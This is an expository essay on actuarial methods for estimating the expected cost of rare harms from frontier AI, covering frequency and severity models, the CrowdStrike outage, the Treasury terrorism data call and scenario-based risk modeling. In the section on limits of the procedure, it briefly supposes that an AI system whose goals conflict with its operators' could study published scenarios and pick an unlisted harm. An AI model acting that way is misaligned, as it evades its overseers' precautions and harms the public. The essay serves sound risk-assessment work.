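# Estimating the Expected Cost of Unpredictable Harms from Frontier AI

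## What the estimate is, and why no market price supplies it

Frontier AI systems are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A single model can write software, draft contracts and answer a firm's customers. Such systems may also cause large harms. Some of these have never happened, so there are no past losses to average and no market price from which to infer their cost. An analyst can still estimate the *expected cost* of these harms, in money per year, by judging how likely each one is and how large the loss would be, and multiplying the two.

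The estimate uses two quantities that predate AI. International safety standards define risk by the probability and severity of harm to people, as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out. The paper also finds that frontier AI changes too fast for a stable scientific consensus to form, which makes both quantities harder to estimate than for a medical device or a bridge.

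### Frequency times severity

The expected cost over a period is the sum, across possible harms, of how often each occurs times its average loss. Actuaries call these factors *frequency* and *severity*.

The following example and its figures are invented. A developer sells one AI model to thousands of firms, which use it to take orders, schedule staff and deal with customers. A faulty update makes the model's output useless, and business halts at many of these firms at once. If the chance of such an outage is 2% a year and the average loss is $10 billion, the expected cost is 0.02 × $10 billion, or $200 million a year.

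Nobody would ever receive a bill for $200 million. In most years the outage costs nothing, and in a rare year it costs billions. A standard insurance model, the compound Poisson process, describes this pattern, and Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, take it as their starting point for AI catastrophes. The total loss in a year is

S = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Zₙ

where n, the number of harmful events in the year, is random, and each Z is the random loss from one event. "Poisson" means that events arrive independently of one another at a constant average rate, written λ. The simple version also takes the losses to come from one common distribution and to have no connection with the number of events.

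The open actuarial textbook chapter *Aggregate Loss Models* derives the mean in two steps. Given n events, the expected total is n times the average loss, μ. Averaging over n, which has mean λ, gives λμ, or frequency times severity. The variance, which measures how widely the yearly totals scatter, is λ times the average of the *squared* loss, so large losses affect the variance far more than the mean.

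For the hypothetical outage, λ is 0.02. About 98 years in 100 have no outage, and about one year in 5,000 has two or more. If every outage costs exactly $10 billion, the standard deviation of the yearly total is about $1.4 billion, seven times the mean of $200 million. If instead half of all outages cost $5 billion and half cost $15 billion, the mean stays the same but the standard deviation rises to about $1.6 billion. The chance of a decade with no outage is about 82%, so ten years without one would be weak evidence that 0.02 was too high.

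Separating frequency from severity is useful because different things change them. More thorough testing of updates would make the outage less frequent without changing its severity. If more firms came to depend on the same model, the outage would be more severe even if the fault were no more likely. For several harms, the analyst calculates λμ for each and adds the results. The averages can be added even when the harms tend to occur together, though the total then varies more.

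The assumptions are crude for a technology that changes every few months. A constant rate is doubtful when developers replace their models so often, and one incident may well change the odds of the next. Carpenter and colleagues themselves call the model simplistic and note that far more complicated ones exist. Their larger worry is that all of these models require an analyst to know "something about what could go wrong" before writing down a distribution of losses.

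### Whose loss the figure counts

The $10 billion in the invented case is the total cost to society. People often confuse it with two smaller amounts, the part insurers would pay and the part the developer could be made to pay. The three amounts can differ widely, as a real outage shows.

On July 19, 2024, the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike released a defective update to its Falcon software, and about 8.5 million Windows computers crashed. AI was not involved, but as in the invented case, a single fault at one supplier harmed many clients. The analytics and insurance firm Parametrix estimated the direct loss to the Fortune 500, the largest American companies, at $5.4 billion, excluding Microsoft (*CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion*, 2024). The cost to society was higher. Cappelletti's *CrowdStrike Disruption* (2024) points out that the figure leaves out foreign companies, smaller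 American ones, and firms that lost business only because a supplier had gone down.

Parametrix expected cyber insurance to cover only a small part of its estimated total loss, 10% to 20%, or $540 million to $1.08 billion, because large companies carry much of their own risk and buy policies with limits that are low relative to their possible losses. Policy terms reduced the insured share further in some cases. Cappelletti, an actuary, notes that some cyber policies cover only malicious acts, and that coverage for lost business usually starts several hours into an interruption, while a fix for the CrowdStrike fault was public within twelve hours. Estimates of the insured loss differed widely even after the event. The modeling firm CyberCube estimated $400 million to $1.5 billion, according to Cybersecurity Dive, whereas Cappelletti reports a preliminary worldwide figure from Fitch Ratings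 of $5 billion to $9 billion, which is hard to reconcile with the Parametrix and CyberCube estimates.

The amount CrowdStrike might owe depends more on law than on economics. Delta Air Lines claimed $500 million in lost revenue and extra costs, and CrowdStrike's lawyer replied that the company's liability should be less than $10 million, the Associated Press reported in Fortune's *Delta and CrowdStrike clash over $500 million outage blame* (2024). Software contracts commonly cap the supplier's liability, often at the price of the software. Lawyers told TechTarget that proof of gross negligence would override the cap in Delta's contract, and Gizmodo reported that a Georgia judge has allowed Delta to try to prove it. The same harm could therefore cost CrowdStrike a few million dollars or several hundred million, depending on how a court judges its testing of the update.

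These amounts overlap, so adding them would count some losses twice. When an insurer or a developer pays a client, the payment shifts the loss to the payer but doesn't reduce the total loss to society. Part of the total may also be an *external cost*, meaning harm that falls on people other than the developer and its customers and that the developer does not pay for. Delta's stranded passengers, for example, were not CrowdStrike's customers.

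In the invented case, suppose that insurers cover 15% of the $10 billion and contracts limit the developer's payments to $100 million. The same 2% chance then gives an expected cost of $200 million a year to society, $30 million to insurers and $2 million to the developer. Using the developer's figure as the expected cost to society would understate it by a factor of 100.

Different users need different figures. An insurer needs the insured loss to set a premium. Developers and their investors look first at liability, although a developer may also lose customers and reputation, and its shareholders may sue if its share price falls, as CrowdStrike's did. A regulator deciding what precautions to require needs the cost to society, especially if the public will be paying for the damage. To judge whether a developer took enough care, a court may need an estimate of the harm the developer could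 have foreseen.

### Risk, Knightian uncertainty and unlisted harms

The 2% in the invented case was not based on any evidence. An analyst could replace it with a more reliable number for some kinds of harm than for others.

Past records give the frequency of some AI harms. For example, a provider that logs short interruptions to its hosted AI service knows how many occurred last year and how long each lasted. A client can estimate its loss by multiplying the hours lost by the value of an hour of business. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight reserved the word *risk* for cases like this, in which the distribution of outcomes across a group of instances is known, either by calculation, as with dice, or from statistics of past experience.

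Knight used *uncertainty* for cases in which no such group of instances exists, generally because the situation is "in a high degree unique". Later writers call this *Knightian uncertainty* and usually define it as knowing the possible events but being unable to assign them probabilities. One example is an attack in which an AI model helps a terrorist make a nerve agent. Carpenter and colleagues sketch such an attack on the New York subway in enough detail for an insurer to begin counting losses, but there is no set of past attacks from which to calculate a rate. The invented outage is another example, because one similar event, the CrowdStrike failure, is not enough to form a group.

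*Unlisted harms* are harms that nobody has yet described. No one can give a true example, because a harm leaves the category once somebody names it. The closest AI illustration is the damage that may one day come from a use of a frontier model that no user has thought of yet. Carpenter and colleagues sort events into the observed, the imagined and those that "God alone knows", and in their scheme events move only toward the observed. They hold that nobody can anticipate every path by which a highly capable model might cause extreme harm. Faulkner, Feduzi and Runde (2016) treat eventualities that no one imagines beforehand as a separate form of uncertainty, which the classic papers on the subject left out. Knight had briefly allowed for it in a remark about occurrences "so revolutionary and unexpected by any one" that they hardly count as errors of judgment.

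Carpenter and colleagues call this condition "radical uncertainty", a term they take from the economists Kay and King's *Radical Uncertainty* (2020). Kay and King use it more broadly, for any uncertainty that a person can resolve neither by looking up the answer nor with a known probability distribution. Most of it lies between the improbable and the unimaginable. A pandemic from a new virus fits this definition. Many people expected one, but nobody could have given the odds of its starting in Wuhan in December 2019. The invented outage is also radically uncertain in this sense, even though anyone can describe it.

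An analyst who faces Knightian uncertainty can still write down a number as a statement of belief, but can't do so for a harm that nobody has listed. Knight himself thought that people facing one-off decisions do this all the time, expressing an opinion as so many successes in so many trials and then treating it like any other probability. Milton Friedman rejected Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty altogether, arguing that economists may treat people as if they attached a probability to every conceivable event. Kay's essay *Radical Uncertainty*, which has the same title as the book, quotes Friedman and disagrees, because Kay thinks that making up numbers helps no one understand this kind of uncertainty. Whoever is right, the 2% is an opinion and should be labelled as one. Unlisted harms add no term to the sum, so the total is too low by an unknown amount unless the analyst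 has overstated something else.

### Fair value without a market

Many costs require no such opinions, because an analyst can look up a price. Valuing something at the price of actual trades in it or in close equivalents is called *mark-to-market*. Where no usable trades exist, the alternative is to calculate a value from assumptions, which is called *mark-to-model*. Accountants have had to distinguish the two carefully because companies hold many assets that are rarely traded.

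The IFRS Foundation's *International Financial Reporting Standard 13 Fair Value Measurement* (IFRS 13), which applies in most countries outside the United States, defines fair value as the price at which an asset would sell, or that someone would charge to take over a liability, in an orderly transaction on the valuation date. IFRS 13 and the American standard, ASC 820, rank the inputs to a valuation in the same three levels.

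| Level | Inputs | Example in finance | Counterpart for the invented outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Quoted prices in active markets for the identical item | A listed share | The price of a traded contract that pays out on exactly this outage |
| 2 | Other observable inputs, such as prices of similar items or interest rates | A bond valued from the yields of similar bonds | Premiums for insurance against similar outages |
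| 3 | Unobservable inputs | A stake in a private start-up | The 2% frequency and the $10 billion average loss |

Broadly, mark-to-market covers Levels 1 and 2, and mark-to-model covers Level 3. An estimate's level depends on its inputs, not its method, and the lowest-level input that significantly affects the result sets the level of the whole estimate. No exchange quotes a contract on the invented outage. Some inputs are observable, such as the client firms' daily revenue, but nobody can observe the 2%, and changing it to 1% would halve the answer to $100 million. The whole estimate is therefore Level 3, however good the revenue data. Most severe AI harms are in the same position or a worse one. Carpenter and colleagues list attacks on power grids, engineered pathogens and military escalation among the catastrophes AI might cause, and even the shape of the loss distribution is unknown for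 each of them.

The correspondence is an analogy, since accounting rules deal with what a company owns or owes, and much AI harm would fall on people to whom the developer owes nothing. The analogy is also limited because even a good market price would not equal the expected cost to society. A fair value includes whatever extra a buyer or seller would demand for bearing risk, so an insurer would probably want more than $200 million a year to take on the whole outage. A premium in the young market for AI insurance would also reflect only the losses the policy covers.

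The other limit is that an analyst has no initial price to calibrate the model against, because nobody has bought the invented outage. When a bank buys an unusual asset at a market price, the IFRS Foundation's standard requires the bank to adjust its model until it reproduces that price on the day of purchase.

When another accounting rule calls for the fair value of something that has no market, the company must assume that a sale takes place and estimate the price from the best information it has, including the assumptions about risk that buyers would make. Model-based values have had a poor reputation since the 2008 financial crisis, and the standard requires more disclosure for Level 3 than for the other levels: the method, figures for the significant unobservable inputs, and how changes in those inputs would affect the value. For the invented outage, an analyst who followed the same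 practice would publish the 2% frequency and the $10 billion loss alongside the $200 million estimate. The analyst would add that any frequency between 1% and 4% seemed reasonable, which puts the expected cost between $100 million and $400 million a year.

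## Listing harms that have not happened yet

The $200 million estimate covers a single harm. To estimate the expected cost of a frontier model, an analyst needs a list of harms. A list drawn only from past incidents is too short, because the worst harms are often ones that have never happened.

### Why past incidents are not enough

Before September 11, 2001, commercial property and casualty policies in the United States generally did not exclude terrorism, probably because no earlier attack had caused losses as large as that day's. The attacks cost insurers about $59 billion in 2024 dollars, according to the Federal Insurance Office's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026). Insurers then began to exclude terrorism from their policies.

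The writer Nassim Taleb calls this mistake the *Lucretius problem*, after the Roman poet. It is the belief that every possible harm has already happened, and that nothing can be worse than the worst event on record. Carpenter and colleagues apply the idea to AI and describe two ways the record can mislead. The largest losses may keep growing, or very bad events may become more frequent as people learn how to cause them.

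A short record is a poor guide to rare harms, even when conditions stay the same. An analyst relying on ten years of records would estimate the expected cost of the invented outage at zero if none occurred in that time, or at $1 billion a year if one $10 billion outage did. No ten-year record could lead to the correct figure of $200 million a year.

A record can also look full while missing most of the possible harms. Fifty different harms, each with a frequency of 2% a year, would together cause about one event a year. After ten years the record would contain about ten events, but only about nine of the fifty harms.

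Drug regulators have an easier task because they know that a new drug may damage the liver, what that damage looks like and what it costs. The main unknown is how often the drug will cause it. Carpenter and colleagues point out that medicine took more than a century to develop the vocabulary and reporting systems for counting such harms. AI developers have begun similar work with *red-teaming*, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous before its release, though they can only try what they have thought of.

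### Writing a scenario and pricing it

Carpenter and colleagues use the term "dark speculation" for a procedure meant to lengthen the list of harms without waiting for disasters. It combines scenario writing and underwriting, two tasks that different people usually do. A *scenario* is a specific account of a harmful event, detailed enough for someone to estimate its losses. *Underwriting* is an insurer's work of estimating the likelihood and size of a loss and setting terms for covering it. Only the estimating matters here, since nobody has to sell a policy.

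An agency, which could be an insurer, a non-profit organization or a government body, runs the procedure in rounds:

1. The agency writes one scenario.
2. A separate group of underwriters estimates how likely the event is over a given period, and how much it would cost if it happened.
3. During the round, the underwriters also watch for real events and update their estimates of those.
4. The agency pools the estimates into a total for all the harms that people have observed or imagined so far, multiplying frequency by severity for each.
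5. The agency publishes the scenario and the revised estimates.
6. The agency writes a new scenario, and the next round begins.

Each round identifies one previously unimagined event. Carpenter and colleagues call the resulting total the "process-knowable risk estimate" because it covers only events that this process can identify.

They define a scenario strictly, as a chain of events, each linked to the next by an actor and an action, with no relevant step left out. The actors can be people, machines or nature. The most useful scenarios also include a step where someone could have reduced the loss by acting differently. In the subway attack described earlier, that step is the terrorist's request to the AI model for a cheap poison. If the developer watched for such requests, security agencies could check nearby laboratories before anyone made the nerve agent.

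In one possible scenario for the invented outage, the developer sends a faulty update to all its clients at once at 8 a.m. on a Monday. The model's output becomes useless at 4,000 firms, few of which have kept another way to take orders or schedule staff, and the developer needs three days to restore service. After reading this, the underwriters give the same two figures used so far, 2% a year and $10 billion. The scenario also suggests a precaution, since the same fault would have cost far less if the developer had first sent the update to a hundred firms.

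Detail makes a loss easier to estimate, but it also makes the frequency harder to define. The chance that the outage happens in exactly this way, on a Monday at 8 a.m., is close to zero. The 2% has to refer to the whole class of outages that the scenario represents, so the underwriters need to know which outages belong to that class. Carpenter and colleagues leave open which details are enough to judge how likely and how severe an event is, but they require that the categories not overlap when the analyst adds them up. If one team describes a faulty update and another describes a corrupted model that halts the same firms, including both could count the same $200 million twice.

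### The terrorism data call

Carpenter and colleagues take their model from an exercise the US Treasury already runs. Congress created the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program in 2002, after insurers began excluding terrorism. Under the program, insurers must offer terrorism coverage to businesses, and the government shares the losses from a large attack. An insurer first pays a deductible equal to 20% of its relevant premiums from the previous year. The government then pays 80% of the insurer's losses above that amount, until the industry's combined insured losses reach $100 billion for the year.

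The Treasury collects information from insurers every year, in what it calls a *data call*, to see whether the program works. The first data call, in 2016, was voluntary (Insurance Journal, 2016). Participation became mandatory in 2017, and the Treasury has included questions about an imaginary attack every year since then.

The US Treasury's *2026 Terrorism Risk Insurance Program Data Call* (2026) requires a response from all insurers that sell the relevant kinds of commercial property and casualty insurance, with a few exceptions. Insurers with less than $10 million in relevant premiums are exempt. The Federal Insurance Office, the part of the Treasury that runs the exercise, estimates that this exempts 350 to 400 companies a year, which together have about 0.3% of the market. Other small insurers must report their premiums and policies but do not receive the questions about the attack,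 which go to large domestic insurers, certain foreign insurers and captives (insurers owned by the companies they insure).

The US Treasury's *Terrorism Risk Insurance Program 2026 Data Call* (2026), the form for large insurers, contains the full scenario. On June 10, 2025, at 11 a.m., terrorists seize a cargo jet loaded with fuel as it takes off from Dulles airport. They blow it up 70 meters above Ashburn, Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centers. The explosion damages eleven data centers and an energy substation. Insurers are to assume that property within 100 meters is a total loss, that damage falls to 50% and then 25% farther out, and that 40% of insured workers inside the 500-meter zone die.

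At the same moment, the terrorists use malware to disable the US operations of a large cloud provider. A quarter of its services return after 18 hours, a quarter after 36, a quarter after 72 and the rest after 168. Services are down for about three days on average, and an insurer can combine that schedule with its clients' revenue to estimate what it would owe them for lost business. This half of the scenario closely resembles the invented outage, since one supplier fails and its customers cannot work.

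Each insurer estimates the total loss on its policies, then divides it among its policyholders, itself, its reinsurers (the companies that insure insurers) and the government. The Treasury tells insurers to leave out ransom payments, legal liability and fines. It estimates that the whole form takes about 90 hours to complete, although most of the pages deal with premiums and policies rather than the attack.

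The Federal Insurance Office published the answers in June 2026. The three groups of insurers projected a total of about $14.6 billion in insured losses, nearly $13 billion of it from the cloud failure. The government would pay about $4.8 billion and later recover 140% of that through surcharges on commercial policies. The previous year's scenario, an attack in Newark, New Jersey, had produced only about $1.5 billion.

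The $14.6 billion may combine losses from different events, because the Treasury told each insurer to assume the failure of whichever large cloud provider would cost that insurer the most. If insurers chose different providers, the total is higher than the loss from any single provider's failure. In other respects it is too low, because it omits small insurers, liability claims and uninsured losses. The comparable figure in the invented case is the insured loss of $1.5 billion, or 15% of $10 billion.

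Treasury scenarios can be far more severe. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026), in an essay for the online publication AI Frontiers, cite a modeled attack on nuclear power plants in which a large release of radioactive material causes more than $240 billion in losses, over twice the program's yearly limit on insured losses. No such attack has happened, so a list of past incidents would not include it. According to the essay, at least 90% of the relevant insurers respond, and the program spends $4 million to $7 million a year. That figure presumably excludes the hours insurers spend on the form.

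The Treasury's data call asks insurers how much the attack would cost them but not how likely it is, and dark speculation requires both. The Federal Insurance Office does use a commercial model that simulates both the frequency and the severity of cyberattacks, but it runs this model separately from the scenario. The Treasury can add the insurers' answers together because each insurer reports the loss on its own policies. In dark speculation, however, several underwriters would give different estimates of the same frequency, and Carpenter and colleagues provide no rule for combining them.

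### A data call for AI

In the essay, published in August 2026, Carpenter and colleagues propose that the US government set up a similar exercise for catastrophic AI risks. They begin with an April 2026 meeting, where the Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve met with leading banks to discuss the dangers of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos. They take the meeting as a sign that neither government nor business was prepared for such a model.

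The argument for involving insurers is that they can add loss estimates to existing work. Research organizations such as RAND already run war games in which people lose control of an AI model, and governments have learned something from them about how to respond. But nobody systematically estimates the losses these scenarios would cause. Insurers have the actuaries and computing capacity to do this, and they routinely make such estimates with their own money at stake. A government can also require them to take part. The insurance market Lloyd's, which has run disaster scenarios for decades, drew on 57 underwriting firms in 2023, whereas more than 700 companies were expected to answer the Treasury's data call in 2017. If the 700 include small insurers, which now skip the scenario, the comparison somewhat overstates the Treasury's reach.

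The cost of an AI catastrophe could be harder to estimate than that of a terrorist attack. The Treasury's scenarios describe local events, while a harmful AI model might cause damage in many countries, and one disaster might set off others. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge these differences but reply that much of the damage would be of a familiar kind. The losses from a biological weapon or a large cyberattack depend little on whether AI helped to bring it about, so existing estimates for such attacks can also be used for AI catastrophes.

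That reply is persuasive for severity but doesn't help with frequency, where AI might make the greatest difference. An AI model that gives expert advice to people who could not otherwise make a weapon changes the number of attacks more than the damage from each. A data call that copied the Treasury's form would leave the frequency part of the estimate blank.

The essay also points out that many people considered terrorism uninsurable in the autumn of 2001, and that a thriving market now exists. But the market depends on the government's promise to share large losses, and the legal scholar Michelle Boardman called terrorism insurance an illusion in 2004. The market's growth shows that insurers will sell coverage when someone else bears most of the extreme risk, but not that they can estimate that risk accurately.

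Another difficulty is that insurers would report only insured losses. To learn the cost to society, the government would also have to ask for total losses, which insurers have less data on and less reason to estimate accurately. The low cost of the Treasury's program is still a good reason to try the exercise. Even if AI scenarios cost ten times as much to price, the yearly bill of $40 million to $70 million would be less than the $200 million expected cost of the one hypothetical outage.

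### What an analyst misses by not speculating

Carpenter and colleagues derive a formula for the value of the exercise. They compare an agency that follows the procedure with an analyst who does not speculate in any organized way. Both know about the harms that have already occurred. The analyst also notices some of the imagined harms, perhaps from the news or from a colleague, and the symbol π stands for the share that the analyst sees anyway. The observed harms cancel when one estimate is subtracted from the other, which leaves, for a single imagined harm,

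shortfall = (π − 1) × λ × μ

where λ is the frequency and μ the average loss, as before. The result is negative because the analyst's estimate is the lower one. For several harms, the shortfalls add up.

In the invented case, suppose that one analyst in four would list the outage, so π is 0.25. The shortfall is (0.25 − 1) × 0.02 × $10 billion, or −$150 million a year, because analysts would count $50 million on average where the agency counts $200 million. Each analyst would count the full $200 million if they listed the outage and nothing if they overlooked it.

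The analyst also underestimates how much yearly losses vary. If every outage costs $10 billion, the standard deviation of the yearly total is about $1.4 billion in the agency's estimate and about $0.7 billion in the analyst's. An insurer that relied on the lower figure would set aside too little money for a bad year.

The gap may narrow with time. As a scenario becomes common knowledge, people notice it without an organized effort, and Carpenter and colleagues allow π to rise from round to round. If π rose to 0.6, the shortfall on the outage would fall to $80 million. They conclude that speculation is most valuable in its early rounds. In their model, the agency should continue as long as another round is worth more than it costs to write and price a scenario. This rule is hard to apply because the value of the next round depends on a harm that nobody has imagined yet.

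The formula measures the shortfall against the agency's own estimate, not the true expected cost. The table compares both estimates with the true expected cost at three outage frequencies within the 1% to 4% range that Section 1 gave as reasonable. All figures are invented.

| True frequency | True expected cost per year | Error of the analyst's $50 million | Error of the agency's $200 million |
|---|---|---|---|
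| 1% | $100 million | $50 million too low | $100 million too high |
| 2% | $200 million | $150 million too low | None |
| 4% | $400 million | $350 million too low | $200 million too low |

The formula gives a shortfall of $150 million in every row, but if the true frequency is 1%, the analyst who didn't speculate has the more accurate estimate. Speculation improves the estimate of this harm only if its true expected cost is above $125 million, the midpoint between the two estimates. The result therefore shows how much a longer list adds to the total, but gives no reason to believe the total is accurate.

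Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, writing that until a catastrophe occurs, "there is no reality check" on the underwriters' losses. They treat the mistakes as random errors that average out to zero, which make the estimate less precise but do not bias it. This assumption favors the procedure, because underwriters who had the same training, used the same software or read the same alarming news would probably err in the same direction, and averaging their answers would not remove the error.

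### Exaggerated scenarios

People who write disaster scenarios may overstate them. Carpenter and colleagues consider this possibility for a "red line event", their term for an event with an expected cost so high that a regulator would prohibit or delay the use of AI.

A more extreme version of the invented outage could spread to banks and payment systems and cost $1 trillion. If the underwriters leave the frequency at 2%, this scenario adds $20 billion a year to the estimate, a hundred times what the original adds. If they decide it would happen once in 100,000 years, it adds only $10 million. The estimate depends almost entirely on whether they lower the frequency when the scenario becomes more extreme.

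Carpenter and colleagues consider two cases. If the underwriters are as anxious as the writers, the procedure can do worse than no speculation at all, because an analyst outside it might have left the scenario out, never having heard of it. This danger is greatest in the early rounds, when there are few other estimates to dilute a bad one. If the underwriters are calmer, they assign lower frequencies to larger imagined losses, and the procedure does better than ordinary public debate, in which a frightening story can spread without anyone asking how likely it is.

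The main reason for keeping writers and underwriters separate is that someone who has spent weeks on a scenario is badly placed to judge that it will almost certainly never happen. A writer's job is to find a path to disaster that nobody has considered, and a good writer will make that path seem plausible. Separate underwriters can accept that the scenario could happen and still give it a very low frequency.

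The argument assumes that the underwriters' experience and expertise make them good at correcting an exaggerated frequency. The model takes this ability for granted, and evidence from the terrorism program can't confirm it either. In the essay, Carpenter and colleagues say that the data calls already give less weight to the least plausible catastrophes, but the 2026 form has no place to enter a probability, so no insurer could have used it to say that an attack was implausible.

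Skeptical underwriters can make the opposite mistake. They learn their trade from past insurance claims, so they are especially prone to the Lucretius problem. An underwriter in 2000 might have dismissed a scenario of hijacked airliners destroying skyscrapers in New York as an exaggeration. Keeping the two groups apart protects the estimate against overexcited writers, but an agency would need some other check on underwriters who reject an event only because it has never happened.

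### Limits of the procedure

Carpenter and colleagues list several further weaknesses in their model. They assume that events are independent, which would be wrong if a newly discovered software flaw led to a series of attacks, or if damage to a power grid spread to transportation and finance. They also treat the decision-maker as risk-neutral, so a 2% chance of losing $10 billion counts the same as a certain loss of $200 million. Most governments and companies would pay more to avoid the first.

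Publishing the scenarios may be dangerous because terrorists could learn from them. An AI system whose goals conflict with those of its operators could also read what people have prepared for and choose a harm that is not on the list. Carpenter and colleagues therefore suggest keeping some scenarios private. Keeping them private conflicts with the fifth step of their procedure and makes it harder for different groups to share and compare their work.

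The writers may also bias the list by staying close to past events, preferring dramatic stories to dull ones, or concentrating on the fields they know best. Carpenter and colleagues recommend using diverse teams and auditing how they work, but hold that even biased speculation is better than none if it produces new scenarios. The row for a 1% frequency in the table above shows an exception, because adding a new scenario with an inflated estimate can make the total less accurate.

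They also warn regulators that being able to imagine the end of the world does not justify the strictest possible rules. An exercise that includes the worst case should also consider how people would respond to it.

A long list can also create false confidence. An agency that has estimated the cost of a hundred scenarios may feel that it has covered nearly everything, and may be less likely to suspect large gaps than an analyst who has estimated none. Carpenter and colleagues mention this risk in a note, but their model cannot measure how much harm remains unimagined.

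### Estimating how many scenarios are missing

Two teams that list harms independently can roughly estimate how many harms both have missed. They can use *capture-recapture*, a method ecologists developed to count animals. Ecologists catch some fish in a lake, mark them and release them, then catch a second batch and count how many have marks. If most do, the first catch must have included most of the fish in the lake. Software engineers use the same reasoning in code inspections, where two reviewers search a program separately for defects and then compare their lists.

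Suppose that two teams independently list harms from the developer's AI model. In this invented example, one team lists 40 and the other lists 30, and 20 harms appear on both lists. The first team found 20 of the second team's 30 harms, or two-thirds. If it also found two-thirds of all the harms that exist, then its 40 harms are two-thirds of the total, and the total is 60. The general formula multiplies the lengths of the two lists and divides by the overlap:

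estimated total = (40 × 30) ÷ 20 = 60

Together the teams have listed 50 different harms (40 + 30, minus the 20 that are on both lists). About 10 harms are therefore missing from both lists.

The calculation assumes that every harm is equally easy to find. Some software defects are much easier to find than others, and the same is surely true of harms from AI. Both teams find the easy ones, which makes the overlap large and the estimated total too small.

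A second set of invented numbers shows how large the error can be. Suppose there are 80 harms, 32 obvious and 48 obscure. Each team finds 24 of the obvious harms, with 18 in common. The first team also finds 16 of the obscure harms and the second finds 6, with 2 in common. The lists again contain 40 and 30 harms with an overlap of 20, so the formula again gives 60. Together the lists contain 50 different harms, so the estimate implies that 10 are missing. In fact 30 are missing, and 28 of those are obscure.

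Teams that are not independent cause the same error. If both have read the same reports on AI risk, or have asked the same AI model for ideas, their lists will overlap more than they would by chance. The method also misses any harm that neither team could have imagined. The estimate of 10 is therefore better read as a minimum.

Mistakes in comparing the lists can push the estimate the other way. Someone must decide whether "a faulty update halts business" and "the model's output becomes useless" describe the same harm. If a strict judge found only 15 matches instead of 20, the estimated total would rise from 60 to 80. The agency should set the matching rules before it sees the lists.

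Even a perfect count of the missing harms would leave their cost unknown. Ten minor faults might add almost nothing to the $200 million, while one engineered pathogen could cost many times that amount. The count is most useful for deciding whether to hold another round of listing. There is less reason to do so when two teams' lists are almost identical than when they overlap little, unless the teams agree only because they think alike.

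## Estimating how likely a harm is and how large it would be

In the invented case, the underwriters estimated the frequency at 2% a year in a single judgment. Someone who disagrees can offer a different number, but neither side can tell which part of the scenario they disagree about. Splitting the scenario into steps replaces that judgment with several smaller ones, and the developer may already have data on some of them.

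### Splitting the outage into steps

Suppose that the developer introduces about two serious faults a year while updating its model. One fault in ten passes the tests that the developer runs before a release. Of those that pass, one in ten spreads to thousands of client firms before the developer withdraws the update. The frequency of the outage is then

2 faults a year × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.02 a year

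or 2%, as before. All three figures are invented.

The analyst can split the loss in the same way. In the scenario, 4,000 firms are without the model for three days, so a loss of $10 billion is about $830,000 per firm per day. A firm's accountant could judge whether a day without the model would cost that much, while few people could judge whether $10 billion is a reasonable total.

The outage happens once in fifty years on average, too rarely for any developer to have a useful record of it. But serious faults happen twice a year, and one passes testing about every five years, so the developer's logs contain good evidence on how often faults occur and a little on how often they pass testing. The developer could learn more by planting 100 faults in trial versions and counting how many its tests miss. If the tests missed ten, the true share of faults missed would probably lie between about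 5% and 17%, provided that real faults are no harder to find than planted ones.

Each step's probability must be conditional on the earlier steps having happened. A fault that passes testing is probably subtle, which also makes it harder to notice after release. If 10% of all faults would spread, but 30% of subtle ones would, the probability for the last step should be 30%. The frequency would then be 6% a year, and the expected cost would be $600 million instead of $200 million.

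Overlapping safeguards cause a similar problem. Suppose automatic monitoring catches 75% of the faults that pass testing, and staff who read client complaints catch 60%. If the two work independently, both miss 0.25 × 0.4 = 10% of the faults, which is the figure used above. If they tend to miss the same faults, as many as 25% could spread, which would raise the frequency to 5% a year.

### Six steps from a model's abilities to a loss

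In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) apply this kind of reasoning to frontier AI, using techniques from nuclear power and other high-risk industries. They intend their six-step method for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI systems, but do not claim that it works for slower harms such as job losses. They have tested it in depth only on cyberattacks, and Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) report the results in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*.

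The first step is to choose the scenarios. Combining every type of attacker, target and attack would give hundreds of possibilities, so Murray and colleagues kept only those that resembled past attacks, seemed realistic and involved a useful role for AI. The nine they kept range from fraud by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Choosing by precedent leaves out attacks that only AI would make possible. They accept this bias because they are estimating risk over the next twelve months, when new kinds of attack will probably be a small part of the total. For a longer period, an analyst would also need the scenario writing described in the previous section.

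Step two is to break each scenario into four factors:

expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

Multiplying the first three gives the frequency, and the last is the severity. The chance of success is the most complicated, so the researchers split it further using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts what attackers do into 14 objectives. An attacker has to achieve every objective in the scenario, so the model multiplies the probabilities of achieving each one.

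Splitting a scenario too finely makes the estimate worse. Small steps are easier to judge and to match with tests of what AI can do. But each split limits the estimate to particular routes, and may exclude others that an expert judging the whole attack would have considered. Two experts may also imagine different routes when they estimate the same step, so their combined figures describe no possible attack. Murray and colleagues therefore stop splitting once an expert could estimate a step, and leave out any step the attack could succeed without.

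Step three is to estimate the *baseline*, the risk if attackers had no useful help from AI. The cyber study used incident reports, past cases and statistics from security companies. A specialist reviewed each of the nine models. To test the reviewing, the researchers secretly changed three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one specialist, and the reasons given for those three. He objected to all three, which is encouraging, but the test covered only one reviewer. The baseline data are poor because attackers don't publish their failures and companies often hide successful attacks to protect their reputations.

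Step four is to choose measurements of AI systems that can serve as evidence. The researchers mostly used *benchmarks*, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing AI models, because they are cheap to run on each new model. They looked for benchmarks with realistic tasks, a fixed scoring method and room for models to improve. They examined about two dozen and chose Cybench, which has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software flaws. Neither measures how well a model can deceive people, so for any step that depends on deception, the researchers extrapolated from technical skill.

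Step five links the benchmarks to the factors by having an expert estimate the value each factor would take if attackers had an AI model of a given ability. Step six combines the estimates by *Monte Carlo simulation*. A computer draws a random value for each factor from the range the experts consider possible, calculates the total, and repeats this many times. The output is a range of expected yearly losses instead of a single number.

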